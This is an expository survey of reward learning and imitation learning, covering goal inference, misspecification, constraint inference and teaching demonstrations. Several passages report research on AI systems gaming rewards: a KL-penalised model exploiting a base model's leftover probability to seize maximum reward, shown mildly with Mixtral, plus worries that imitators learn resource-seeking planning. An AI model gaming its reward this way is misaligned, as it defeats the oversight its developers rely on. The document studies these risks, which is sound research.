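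### Separating goals from mistakes

More environments don't necessarily help with the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Most reward learners assume a known model of how a person's goals lead to actions, such as noisy rationality. People also make systematic mistakes, so a learner has to infer both the reward function R and the planner p, which turns a reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. The learner observes only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

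The human's runs beside the cliff fit more than one explanation. The player may want to reach the goal without falling and plan fairly well, or may want to fall and always pick actions that are bad for that purpose. Both explanations predict every move the player made and would make on any other grid. A robot that accepted the second would walk off the cliff, because it would plan competently to achieve what it took to be the player's goal.

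For any reward function, some planner turns it into the observed behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. Whatever a robot then does, its shortfall under some reward function that fits the evidence is at least half of the largest possible.

A preference for simple explanations gives a learner little reason to reject the idea that the player wants to fall, even though that idea seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A program for the sensible explanation might contain a reward function and the instruction to choose the action with the highest value. Putting a minus sign before the reward and changing "highest" to "lowest" gives a program of almost the same length that explains the same behaviour with the opposite goal.

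Some even less useful explanations are probably shorter. A program that contains a person's goal and planner can generate the person's behaviour by applying one to the other, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Three explanations come close to this minimum:

- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they did, and earns a point for each such action.
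- The person wants to avoid exactly what they did, and always picks the worst action.

A sensible explanation of people's behaviour needs more detail than one that assumes they wanted to do exactly what they did, which needs only the behaviour itself. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that treats this as a bias has to specify the size of the bias for each good.

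That explanation also leads back to over-literal copying. If a robot earns a point for each action the person would have taken, its best policy is to repeat them all, including the mistakes.

The results about the reversed goal and the three short explanations follow almost directly from the definitions, if the programming language is reasonable. The claim that every sensible explanation is longer is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, people and even within one person, so behaviour alone can't determine them.

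The companion post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this case with two physical theories that make identical predictions. An engineer can use either theory, so it makes no practical difference which is true. But a robot that acts on a person's behalf needs to know whether the person wants to reach the goal or fall off the cliff. Without further assumptions, it can't learn this by watching the person, no matter how long it watches.

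People judge each other's goals and mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour, and hope that a learner given a few of these could infer the rest. Noisy rationality is one such assumption, and it rules out the player who wants to fall. How well this assumption works for real people depends on how accurate it has to be.

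### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed which errors the standard models of behaviour can tolerate. A learner that assumes people always act optimally tolerates none. One that assumes noisy rationality still infers a reward whose best policy is correct if the person takes the best action more often than any other, even if the person's mistakes don't follow the pattern the model assumes. A wrong value of β doesn't prevent this either. The noisy-rationality model can therefore tolerate a lot of random error, but not a bias that makes the person usually choose wrongly.

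They found no such tolerance for errors in two other assumptions the learner has to make, about how the environment responds to actions and about the discount factor, which determines how much less the person values a reward that comes one step later. At the time, they presumed that a small error in either would still lead to a similar reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then proved that this is not guaranteed. However close the assumed discount factor is to the true one, the learner may settle on a reward that is nearly unrelated to what the person wants.

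An inferred reward can contain bonuses and later deductions that cancel only at the discount factor the learner assumes. Suppose the learner assumes a factor of 0.98, and its reward gives 980 points for entering a room and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At 0.98, the deduction is worth exactly 980 points at the time of entry, so the two amounts cancel. If the true factor is 0.99, the deduction is worth 990, which leaves a 10-point penalty for entering the room that has nothing to do with the person's wishes. Larger bonuses and deductions leave larger penalties, and the person's behaviour doesn't limit their size.

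An arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour can also reverse the inferred preference. Suppose a person takes the left of two routes on 50.1% of all trips, but on only 49.9% of the trips in the recorded sample. The person prefers the left route, but the system infers a preference for the right. Skalse and Abate measure error by how a reward ranks policies, regardless of how strong the preferences are, so they count this as a complete reversal. If the person hardly cares about the route, the error does little harm. But people may also divide their choices evenly because an important decision is difficult, and then the same small error can do serious harm.

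These theorems describe the worst case and don't show how large the errors usually are. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible rewards could exclude some of the worst ones, as long as the true reward stays in the set. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a more hopeful result for demonstrators who are slightly mistaken about the task. If a reward close to the true one explains their behaviour in every environment, the learned reward transfers about as well as the demonstrators do. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because it assumes the demonstrator's reward is nearly right. Skalse and Abate assume only that the behaviour is nearly right, and very different rewards can produce similar behaviour.

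The learner can also be wrong about what the person knew. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that medical records may lack something the doctor saw, just as the corridor recordings lacked the meeting. A good decision then looks like a mistake, and the inferred reward may be misleading. They look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions appear optimal.

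Another response is to assume less about people. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers the preferences of someone who is still learning a task, and whose behaviour therefore changes over time, without assuming that the person is noisily rational.

### Inferring what is forbidden

A robot may not need to know the size of the penalty for falling if it can learn that the cliff is off limits. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) proposes a way to infer such constraints. The learner starts with a known reward, such as reaching a goal quickly, and uses the maximum-entropy model to predict how people would move if nothing were forbidden. It then chooses the constraint that removes the largest share of the predicted probability while still allowing every demonstration.

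Suppose the model expects 60% of walkers to cut across a lawn, but all five recorded walkers go around it. Forbidding the lawn makes each recorded path 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as probable, and the five together about 98 times as probable. Forbidding a corner that only 5% of walkers would have crossed makes the five paths together only 1.3 times as probable. The learner therefore forbids the lawn first, then searches for the next constraint. Forbidding every place that nobody visited would fit the recordings best, so the learner also needs a rule for when to stop. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an objective that balances the fit against the number of constraints.

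In one experiment, Scobee and Sastry learned a reward from recordings of people walking through an empty space. Their method could detect a new obstacle from later recordings of people walking around it.

Inferring a constraint avoids having to estimate the size of a penalty, but it is still ambiguous because different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that methods therefore generally assume the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data. The recordings also don't show whether a missing behaviour is forbidden or impossible. In Scobee and Sastry's example, a car stays below 100 km/h because of the speed limit and accelerates at no more than 4 m/s² because of its engine. The acceleration limit would not need to apply to a car with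 a stronger engine.

This method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration obeys it. If a single driver rolls through a stop sign, the method eliminates "always stop". The method also has trouble when movements are uncertain. Any move near the cliff edge could end in a fall, so a rule against falling doesn't determine how close the robot may go.

### The case for staying close to people

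If an inferred reward can be this wrong, copying people looks more attractive. In the simplified cliff example, a walker who faces a penalty of 1,000 uses care level 7 and falls about once in 512 steps. A robot that copies this care level falls just as rarely and doesn't need to estimate the penalty. A robot that infers a penalty of 10 chooses level 1, where half its moves fail, and falls about once in eight steps. Level 1 is the best choice for a penalty of 10, so better planning would not help.

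The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes the general argument in *Against mimicry*, a post on the website Arbital. A "copycat" predicts what its user would do and does that. It won't carry out an elaborate scheme to take over the world unless the user would do so in its place. This protection is simple to understand and doesn't depend on anyone specifying the right reward. Christiano also suggests that a copycat could learn tasks that are too hard for a person alone, by copying a person who demonstrates them with help from another AI system.

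The serious flaw, according to Christiano, is that a machine usually can't do exactly what a person does. Suppose a person stacks blocks in 3 seconds on 95% of attempts and knocks them over on the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but can knock them over just as the person does. The person never stacks slowly, so the robot never matches the person when it succeeds. If it knocks the blocks over every time, it matches the person 5% of the time, so always failing is the best imitation by this measure.

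Other natural measures of similarity give the same answer. One is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the robot's behaviour, of the logarithm of the ratio between that behaviour's probability for the robot and its probability for the person. If the robot always fails, the divergence is ln(1/0.05), or about 3. If it ever stacks the blocks slowly, the divergence is infinite.

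The person wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which no demonstration shows. Christiano suggests going back to maximising either an inferred reward or a rater's score for how well the robot reproduces the intended behaviour. This brings back some of the risk that made copying attractive, and Christiano still thinks it is worth trying to repair direct imitation.

A copier's safety also depends on what it does in situations the recordings don't cover. The brake-light network, for example, copied competent drivers but doesn't brake for pedestrians.

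### Copying a planner

The machine-learning researcher David Krueger raises a different concern in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*. People make many decisions by planning, so a flexible model that learns to reproduce those decisions may also learn to plan, though probably not in exactly the same way. A person might plan only a limited time ahead, or stop caring about further gains beyond some point, while the model learns to plan without these limits. The model could then have reasons to pursue goals that the person would not, such as acquiring resources.

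Recordings of hour-long tasks might not show how far ahead a person plans, since someone who plans a day ahead may act just like someone who plans a year ahead. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity in a system that learns by copying, because many combinations of goal and planner produce the recorded behaviour.

Krueger lists three objections to the argument. People may rely on information the model doesn't have, in which case the model's solution may look very different from human planning. Small errors in the copied process may be fairly harmless. Developers could also use a type of model that can't plan, though it might be worse at predicting people who do. The post contains no experiment, and Krueger is unsure how much the problem matters.

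### Imitators that ask for help

Copying would be safer if the copier acted only when it was sure that the person might do the same. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that works this way. It assigns a probability to each of many possible models of the demonstrator. At every step, it sets aside the models that are far less probable than the leading ones, then takes each action with the lowest probability that any remaining model gives it. These probabilities often add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the learner asks the demonstrator to act instead.

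For example, suppose one model of a driver gives braking a 90% probability and swerving 10%, while another gives braking 30% and swerving 70%. The learner has a 30% chance of braking, a 10% chance of swerving, and a 60% chance of handing over control. If both models gave the same probabilities, it would never hand over control.

The researchers illustrated the method with a simulated travel agency, where an employee recommends restaurants to three clients. Each client wants features such as vegetarian options or a Michelin star with certain probabilities, and quits if the recommendations clearly follow a different pattern. The learner began with 531,441 possible models of the employee. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average across 20 runs, and no client quit. About three in eight steps involved a client's request, so the learner asked for help with about 4% of requests.

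Cohen and colleagues also proved that the learner asks less and less often, and that events which would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in control remain unlikely with the learner in control. Unlike earlier theory, their proof doesn't assume that the environment restarts after each attempt. It does assume that one of the learner's models exactly matches the demonstrator, which the researchers call infeasible in many settings. As an event becomes less likely under the demonstrator, the bound on its probability under the learner shrinks much more slowly. The bound also protects only against things the demonstrator would rarely do, so the learner may still copy common bad habits.

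Developers often train a language model to earn a high reward, but penalise its KL divergence from a base model that has learned to imitate people by predicting their text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this penalty may not restrain a very capable model. In a new situation, a good predictor can't be certain what people would do, so it gives some probability even to actions that nobody would take. If the base model gives one such action a probability of 1%, a model that always takes it has a divergence of only ln 100, about 4.6, from the base model, but an infinite divergence from real people.

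A predictor that gives more weight to simple explanations is slow to rule out plans that take few words to describe, such as getting the highest possible reward by any means. Cohen and colleagues prove that, once something unprecedented happens, there is a policy that earns almost the maximum reward while its divergence from the base model stays below a fixed limit. The limit depends on the length of a few programs, including ones that describe the reward and the unprecedented event, and not on how much human behaviour the base model has learned from. More data helps only by making simple events less likely to be new, and this happens extremely slowly.

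The theorem concerns an ideal predictor, and Cohen and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were too weak to fail in exactly this way. But they found a milder version of the failure when they trained a model based on Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model. The base model tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and the trained model exploited this. The results were bad but not catastrophic.

Cohen and colleagues propose using the imitator that asks for help as the base model. It gives an action substantial probability only if every plausible model of the demonstrator does, so when it is uncertain, it asks for help instead of leaving options that a reward-maximising model can exploit. The exact version requires too much computation to run, and in 2024 they did not yet have the tools to test an approximation.

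## The coloured-tile experiment: doing a task and teaching it

Most reward learners assume that the demonstrator is simply doing the task, but people who know someone is learning from them often behave differently. Someone cooking a chicken for dinner does it as efficiently as they safely can, while someone teaching a beginner may wash their hands thoroughly and in full view, to show that raw meat mustn't touch other food. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) give this example in *Showing versus doing*, where they measured how people change their behaviour when they teach and whether this helps a reward learner.

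### Detours and loops

The main experiment used a grid of coloured tiles on a computer screen. White tiles were always safe, and reaching a yellow tile earned points and ended the round. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or deduct 2 points, which makes eight possible combinations. Sixty people took part online. After the participants had practised, the researchers told them which colours were safe. One group then played for points, each worth two cents. The other group also played for points, but knew that another person would watch their moves and apply the lessons to a different grid, and that they would earn a larger bonus if that person scored well.

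People who were only doing the task took efficient routes to the goal. People showing the task went out of their way to cross several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. They averaged 1.38 returns to tiles they had already visited, compared with 0.10 in the first group. Both groups earned about the same, because extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty. The theory behind the experiment predicts loops when the penalty for a longer path is close to zero, so teachers who were penalised for each step would probably loop less.

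A loop is informative because the player loses points on every visit to a dangerous tile. Suppose a noisily rational player with β = 1 chooses between an orange tile and a white one that is otherwise just as good. The player steps on the orange tile half the time if it is safe, but only 12% of the time if stepping on it loses 2 points. An observer who began with even odds would give an 81% probability to orange being safe after one such step, and 99% after three.

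Ho and colleagues model this behaviour by assuming that teachers imagine what an observer would conclude:

> P(demonstration | R) ∝ P(R | demonstration)^α

The right-hand side contains the probability that an observer would infer the true reward function R if they thought the demonstrator was just doing the task. The number α sets how strongly the teacher favours informative demonstrations. The same reasoning explains why 2, 18 and 202 are better examples of even numbers than 2, 2 and 2, although both sets are correct. The teaching model fitted people who were showing the task better than a standard planning model did, while the planning model was the better fit for people who were just doing it.

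A simpler experiment with another sixty people gave similar results. Each player moved to one of three possible goals. When the goal was up and to the right, a player who went right first might seem to be heading for another goal in the lower right corner. Players who were showing the goal to a partner more often chose the path that avoided this confusion, although reaching the goal would have revealed it anyway. They also swerved more on the way to the lower right goal, which the model didn't predict.

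The researchers then gave the coloured-tile demonstrations to a standard IRL algorithm. The algorithm assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task, but it still learned the true reward function better from people who were teaching the task than from people who were only doing it. This is because walking repeatedly over orange tiles is good evidence that they are safe, even if the algorithm doesn't treat the loops as teaching.

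The same recordings are worse than ordinary ones for a system that copies actions. The demonstrator looped deliberately, to teach an observer, but behaviour cloning would reproduce the loops when there is nobody left to teach, and it might get stuck in one. Suppose a recording shows the demonstrator stepping back from an orange tile on the first two visits and forward on the third. A cloned policy that sees only its current position and always takes the most probable action will step back from that tile every time, so it never reaches the goal.

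People can learn even more when they know that a demonstrator is teaching. Ho, Littman and colleagues showed the recordings to new participants in a follow-up, *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, and told them that the demonstrator either was or was not trying to communicate. Participants learned better when the demonstrator had in fact been showing the task, and believing that the demonstrator was trying to communicate also helped. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) argue that the distinction between doing a task and teaching it also helps explain what infants and children imitate.

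### A game in which only the person knows the goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models reward learning as a game in which a person and a robot are partners. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot infers it from the person's actions, as in Bayesian IRL. Nobody has to tell the person to teach or the robot to learn, since both get more reward if the robot finds out what the person wants.

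The shared reward also keeps the robot from pursuing an inferred goal for itself. A robot that watches people in the morning could correctly infer that they want coffee. If it adopted their reward function as its own, it would want coffee too. In the cooperative game, the robot's aim is to increase the person's reward, so it has a reason to make them coffee.

Making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make one. A good teacher might show the robot where the spare coffee is and what to do if the pot has been on the hotplate too long. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that doing a task as well as possible isn't always the best demonstration, even when the robot expects the demonstrator to do it that way.

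The proof uses an example in which a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot initially considers all values of θ equally likely. It watches the person make two items, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Making two staples earns 1.02 and making one of each earns 1, so a person just doing the task would make two staples. But the robot would take this as a preference for staples and make 90, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would be worth 50. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. In general, when θ is below one half, the person gives up 1 − 2θ and gains 50 − 90(1 − θ) by making one of each, so this is worthwhile whenever θ is above 41/92, or about 0.45.

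They also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. A demonstrator that simply did the task went straight to the best place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstrator that took the robot's learning into account visited other good places as well, and the robot then did better on every measure. Teaching worked best when the robot expected the demonstrator's behaviour to be moderately noisy. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from it, while one that expects perfection can't tell apart the many reward functions that lead to the same best path.

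The optimal strategies in this theory assume that the person and the robot can coordinate perfectly in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call infeasible in reality. Finding these strategies also takes a lot of computation. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work on what researchers now call assistance games considered at most about ten possible reward functions, while its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰.

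### Grass and pavement

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) proposed that if people teach, a robot could learn more by interpreting their actions as teaching. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked what happens when the robot is wrong about whether a person is teaching. They call a demonstrator literal if the person simply does the task, and pedagogic if the person chooses actions that teach it. Both of the robots they describe infer the reward from the demonstrator's actions rather than merely copying them, but a literal robot assumes the demonstrator is literal, while a pedagogic robot assumes the demonstrator is pedagogic.

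In one example, a robot starts with the information that the pavement is allowed and has to learn whether the grass is too. It watches a person for whom both routes are equally good. If the grass is off limits, everyone uses the pavement. If the grass is allowed, a literal demonstrator walks on it half the time, while a pedagogic demonstrator always walks on it to show that it is allowed.

Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees the person use the pavement. By Bayes' rule, the literal robot's probability that the grass is allowed is

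> (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = 1/3.

The pedagogic robot assumes that a teacher would use the grass if it were allowed, so if the person avoids the grass, the robot assigns a probability of 0 to its being allowed. If the person uses the grass, both robots conclude that it is allowed.

Each robot misreads the other kind of demonstrator. The literal robot learns too little from a teacher who uses the pavement, since it still gives a probability of 1/3 to something the teacher has ruled out. If a literal person just happened to prefer the pavement that day, the pedagogic robot becomes certain, without good reason, that the grass is off limits. Later evidence can't change this, because a probability of 0 stays at 0 under Bayes' rule.

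The table compares the four pairings by the average squared difference between the robot's probability that the grass is allowed and the truth, which is 1 if it is allowed and 0 if it isn't. The average assumes that both possibilities are equally common.

| Robot | Demonstrator | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.06 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.17 |
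| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.25 |

### Why one mistake is never worse than the other

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings come in this order, apart from possible ties, in any game where the person and the robot share a payoff. Write U(H, R) for the payoff when demonstrator H meets robot R. H₀ and R₀ are the literal demonstrator and robot, and H₁ and R₁ are the pedagogic ones. The proof has three steps:

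1. U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic demonstrator.
2. U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because a pedagogic demonstrator adapts to the literal robot and does at least as well with it as a literal demonstrator would.
3. U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because the literal robot is the best response to a literal demonstrator.

Steps 2 and 3 give U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁). Interpreting a teacher literally is therefore always at least as good as interpreting a literal person as a teacher. The proof requires only that the person do at least as well by teaching as by ignoring the robot, so the teaching need not be perfect.

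However, this result doesn't settle which robot to build. It compares a literal robot watching teachers with a pedagogic robot watching people who aren't teaching, but a designer needs to compare the two robots on the same people. If everyone teaches, the pedagogic robot does better, by step 1. In the grass example, if a share q of people teach, the literal robot's average error is 1/6 − q/9 and the pedagogic robot's is (1 − q)/4, so the literal robot is better only if fewer than 60% of people teach.

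### People who were trying to teach

Milli and Dragan tested both robots on the coloured-tile demonstrations, where each robot had to pick the correct one of the eight colour combinations. As the theorem suggests, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching it. But the literal robot also did at least as well as the pedagogic robot with the people who were teaching. This last difference was not statistically significant, so the data don't establish that literal interpretation is better for teachers, but they show no advantage for the pedagogic robot where it should have had one.

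When the researchers replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better, as expected. The problem was therefore that real teachers behaved differently from the model. Some may hardly have been teaching. The pedagogic model was a better fit than the literal model for only 70.0% of the people who were supposed to show the task, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of those who were just doing it.

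Mixing the two kinds of simulated demonstrator in the 70:30 proportion lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot. The mixture explains only part of the result, because at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one. The same is true in the grass example, where 70% is above the break-even point. Real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways that hurt the pedagogic robot more, and Milli and Dragan don't know what these were.

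The pedagogic robot may be fragile because it relies on what people choose not to do. A literal robot can learn that orange is safe when someone walks on it. A pedagogic robot also draws conclusions when a teacher avoids orange, so a teacher who forgot about orange or couldn't be bothered to visit it will mislead the robot. Milli and Dragan suggest that it may be better to make robots easier for people to teach than to make them read more into demonstrations.

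### Predicting people and inferring their goals

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pedagogic robot by giving it a more accurate model of people, in which each action could be either literal or pedagogic. An even mixture of the two predicted the teachers' actions far better than either model alone, but using it didn't improve the robot's inferences.

They show with a small example that better predictions can even lead to worse inferences. In a version with invented details, a person wants tea or coffee and reaches for the teapot, the kettle or the coffee grinder. There are nine recordings, each of a different person. Three of the people wanted tea and six wanted coffee.

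| | Teapot | Kettle | Grinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted tea | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wanted coffee | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Model 1 predicts that coffee drinkers reach for the kettle a third of the time and the grinder two thirds of the time, exactly as in the data. Model 2 reverses these proportions. Both models are correct about tea drinkers. Model 1 makes the recorded actions four times as probable as Model 2 does.

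The robot has to work backwards from the action to the goal. The teapot always means tea and the grinder always means coffee, so the models differ only about the kettle. If tea and coffee are equally likely beforehand, then when someone reaches for the kettle, Model 1 gives each drink 50%, while Model 2 gives coffee 67%. Two of the three people who reached for the kettle did want coffee, so Model 2 is closer. It gives all nine correct goals together a probability of 0.148, compared with 0.125 for Model 1.

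The reversal in this example occurs because the robot starts with even odds although twice as many people wanted coffee. Model 2's error happens to compensate for the wrong prior. If the robot started with a probability of two thirds for coffee, Model 1 would be better at inference as well. A wrong prior probably didn't cause the problem with the coloured tiles, since people demonstrated all eight combinations and even odds were reasonable.

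A more general reason is that a prediction score counts every detail of behaviour, including those that are the same whatever the person wants. A model could raise its score a lot by learning how often people pause or wander, and still be wrong about the few choices that distinguish one goal from another. The robot's inference depends only on how the probability of an action changes from goal to goal.

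Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic about improving the model. They confirm that a tiny error in it can ruin the inferred reward in the worst case, but consider such cases contrived. They then prove that, under certain conditions,

> average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model.

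The number c measures how sharply the probability of an action depends on the reward. The main condition is roughly that, if raising the value of chocolate makes somebody less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further never makes them more likely to choose vanilla. In simulated grids and a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the reward, including in tests with human data.

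This doesn't contradict Milli and Dragan's example, because the formula gives only an upper limit on the error. A better model lowers that limit, but the actual error can still rise beneath it. Researchers should therefore test how well a model of people recovers known goals, as well as how well it predicts actions. The literal model isn't safe by default either. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming noisy rationality when people had other biases harmed reward inference far more than the biases did when the robot knew about them.

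### When a literal robot leaves no way to correct it

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, the strongest reply to Milli and Dragan, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) argue that a literal robot can leave a person with no way to get what they want. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The person wants one of two shapes. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

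Somebody who wants A has to place their block at the side. Somebody who wants B can start with either position, so a literal demonstrator does each half the time. If the robot's initial probability for A is b, then after seeing a block at the side, the literal robot's probability for A is

> 2b / (1 + b).

This is the same calculation as for the pavement, where b = ½ gave a 2/3 probability that the grass is off limits. With b = 0.2, the probability that the person wants shape A is only 1/3, so the robot puts its block on top and completes shape B. If the person puts their block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side, which also completes B. Whenever b is below 1/3, a person who wants A can't get it, however clearly and rationally they act.

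A pedagogic robot assumes that somebody who wanted B would have started on top, because that move clearly indicates B, so it takes a block at the side to mean A. The person can then get either shape, whatever the robot believed beforehand, and loses nothing by signalling. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this interpretation is optimal for fully rational players whenever each goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by using it. They think it makes robots more responsive even if the model of the person is wrong.

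That helps only people who use the signal. Take b = 0.2 again, and suppose 20% of people do want A. The literal robot always builds B, so it is right 80% of the time. With literal people, the pedagogic robot builds A for everyone who wants it but also for half of those who want B, so it is right only 60% of the time. With people who teach, it is always right, so it beats the literal robot overall if more than half of people teach. A person who discovers the signal can also keep using it, whereas someone who wants A from the literal robot can never get it. This is a good argument for pedagogic interpretation when a robot works repeatedly with the same person, but a weaker one when it learns from recordings of strangers. The researchers tested their method only by calculation on the block example, so how readily people would find the signal is still unknown.

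Other evidence that pedagogic interpretation helps also comes mostly from simulations in which teacher and learner suit each other. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, trained simulated robot arms to stack blocks, with 35 possible goals. One teacher earned an extra reward for demonstrations from which it could infer its own goal. If the goal is to put the blue and green blocks together, and a red block is near the green one, this teacher moves the green block to the blue one, away from the red one. Learners that practised inferring goals from their own movements learned faster from this teacher, especially when there were few demonstrations. In language, *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) found that simulated learners who took every word literally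 struggled with a speaker who relied on implied meaning.

### Finding out which kind of person it is

A robot can allow for both assumptions. If it assigns a 70% chance that the person on the pavement is teaching, its probability that the grass is allowed is 0.13, between the two robots' answers of 0 and 1/3. Over several demonstrations, it could also learn which kind of person it is watching, and it could ask when it is unsure.

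In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do this with instructions. The models built block structures for two simulated speakers, Pia and Lisa, who sometimes left out the colour or the number of blocks. Pia's missing detail always matched the previous structure, while Lisa's didn't match it in 8 of 12 cases. After each structure, the model learned what the speaker had wanted.

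GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro became less confident about Lisa's incomplete instructions than about Pia's, by 0.6 and 0.28 points on a four-point scale. The difference was only 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.5. All three remained confident about both speakers' complete instructions, so their loss of confidence was correctly limited to the incomplete ones.

In a second test, a correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and each question took away 5. Asking and then building correctly therefore earned 5 points, while making the usual guess earned 10 with Pia and lost 3.3 on average with Lisa. Once a model had learned the difference between Pia and Lisa, it should have asked Lisa about every incomplete instruction and Pia about none. GPT-5.1 asked them both almost no questions. Gemini asked Pia 11.75 questions on average and Lisa 12, while Claude asked Pia 8.5 and Lisa 9.5. In a related study,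 people who asked any questions did so on 28% of trials with Pia and 37% with Lisa, although their questions were never answered.

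## Robots that infer what a teacher meant

The speakers in the block-building tests left out a colour or a number, and people who teach robots also convey their goals imperfectly. They slip, move objects that have nothing to do with the goal, or struggle with a slow joystick, and the recording doesn't mark these actions as unintended. The vision-language-action models that relied on shortcuts had no way to correct for this. Other robot systems each try to correct one kind of mismatch between what a teacher showed and what the teacher meant, and each relies on an assumption about people that can be wrong.

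### Teachers who slip

The method in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, called Counter-BC, assumes that a clumsy teacher's actions are usually close to the right ones. Training has three steps:

1. For each recorded action, the software samples other actions within a distance Δ of it. The teacher might have meant any of these.
2. It takes the probabilities that the current policy π gives to the sampled actions and rescales them to add up to 1. The result is π̂.
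3. It adjusts the policy to reduce the penalty below, then repeats steps 2 and 3.

> −Σ π̂(a′ | s) log π(a′ | s), summed over the sampled actions a′.

Here the penalty is lowest when the policy is certain of any one action within Δ of the recorded action, rather than only the recorded action itself, as in ordinary cloning. The penalty for a single recording therefore doesn't determine which of these actions the teacher meant. The policy's choice depends on recordings from similar situations, because a neural network tends to give similar answers in them.

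Suppose the puck is in almost the same place in three recordings, and the teacher moves the paddle sideways at speeds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With Δ at 0.4, any speed between 0.3 and 0.6 is close enough to all three, so the policy can use a single speed. A cloned policy would reproduce the teacher's spread of speeds.

Twenty people each used a joystick for two minutes to make a robot arm hit an air-hockey puck. The researchers trained policies on random samples from the pooled recordings, totalling 10 to 160 seconds of play, and tested each method 50 times. Robots trained with Counter-BC hit the puck significantly more often than those trained with plain cloning or two other methods for imperfect data, and needed less time per hit. In simulation, Counter-BC scored 10% higher than cloning at crossing a road junction, 39% higher at balancing a pole and 21% higher at moving a can. Counter-BC took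 about five times as long to train.

The designer has to choose Δ, which requires some idea of how clumsy the teachers are. When Δ is 0, the method is ordinary cloning, and when Δ has no limit, a policy that always takes the same action fits any recording perfectly. The researchers recommend values from 0.2 to 0.5 when the largest action has size 1. If Δ is far larger than the teachers' errors, the robot can do worse than it would with ordinary cloning. The method also works less well when there are several good actions. If some teachers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the robot will probably learn only one route, and if the teachers have different goals, it will probably learn only one goal.

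Treating nearby actions as interchangeable can also be dangerous. A paddle that is slightly off may still hit the puck, but a cup put down slightly too far to one side may fall off the table. The researchers advise using a smaller Δ, or a different measure of distance, when numerically similar actions have different effects.

### Which results did the teacher want?

Even a teacher who makes no mistakes can produce side effects. *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (Huang, Chao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a person who moves a box of crackers into a storage area and then puts a bowl on the stove. The person may have wanted the crackers in storage, or the box may just have been in the way. A robot that copies every result will put the crackers in storage even if the person only wanted the bowl on the stove.

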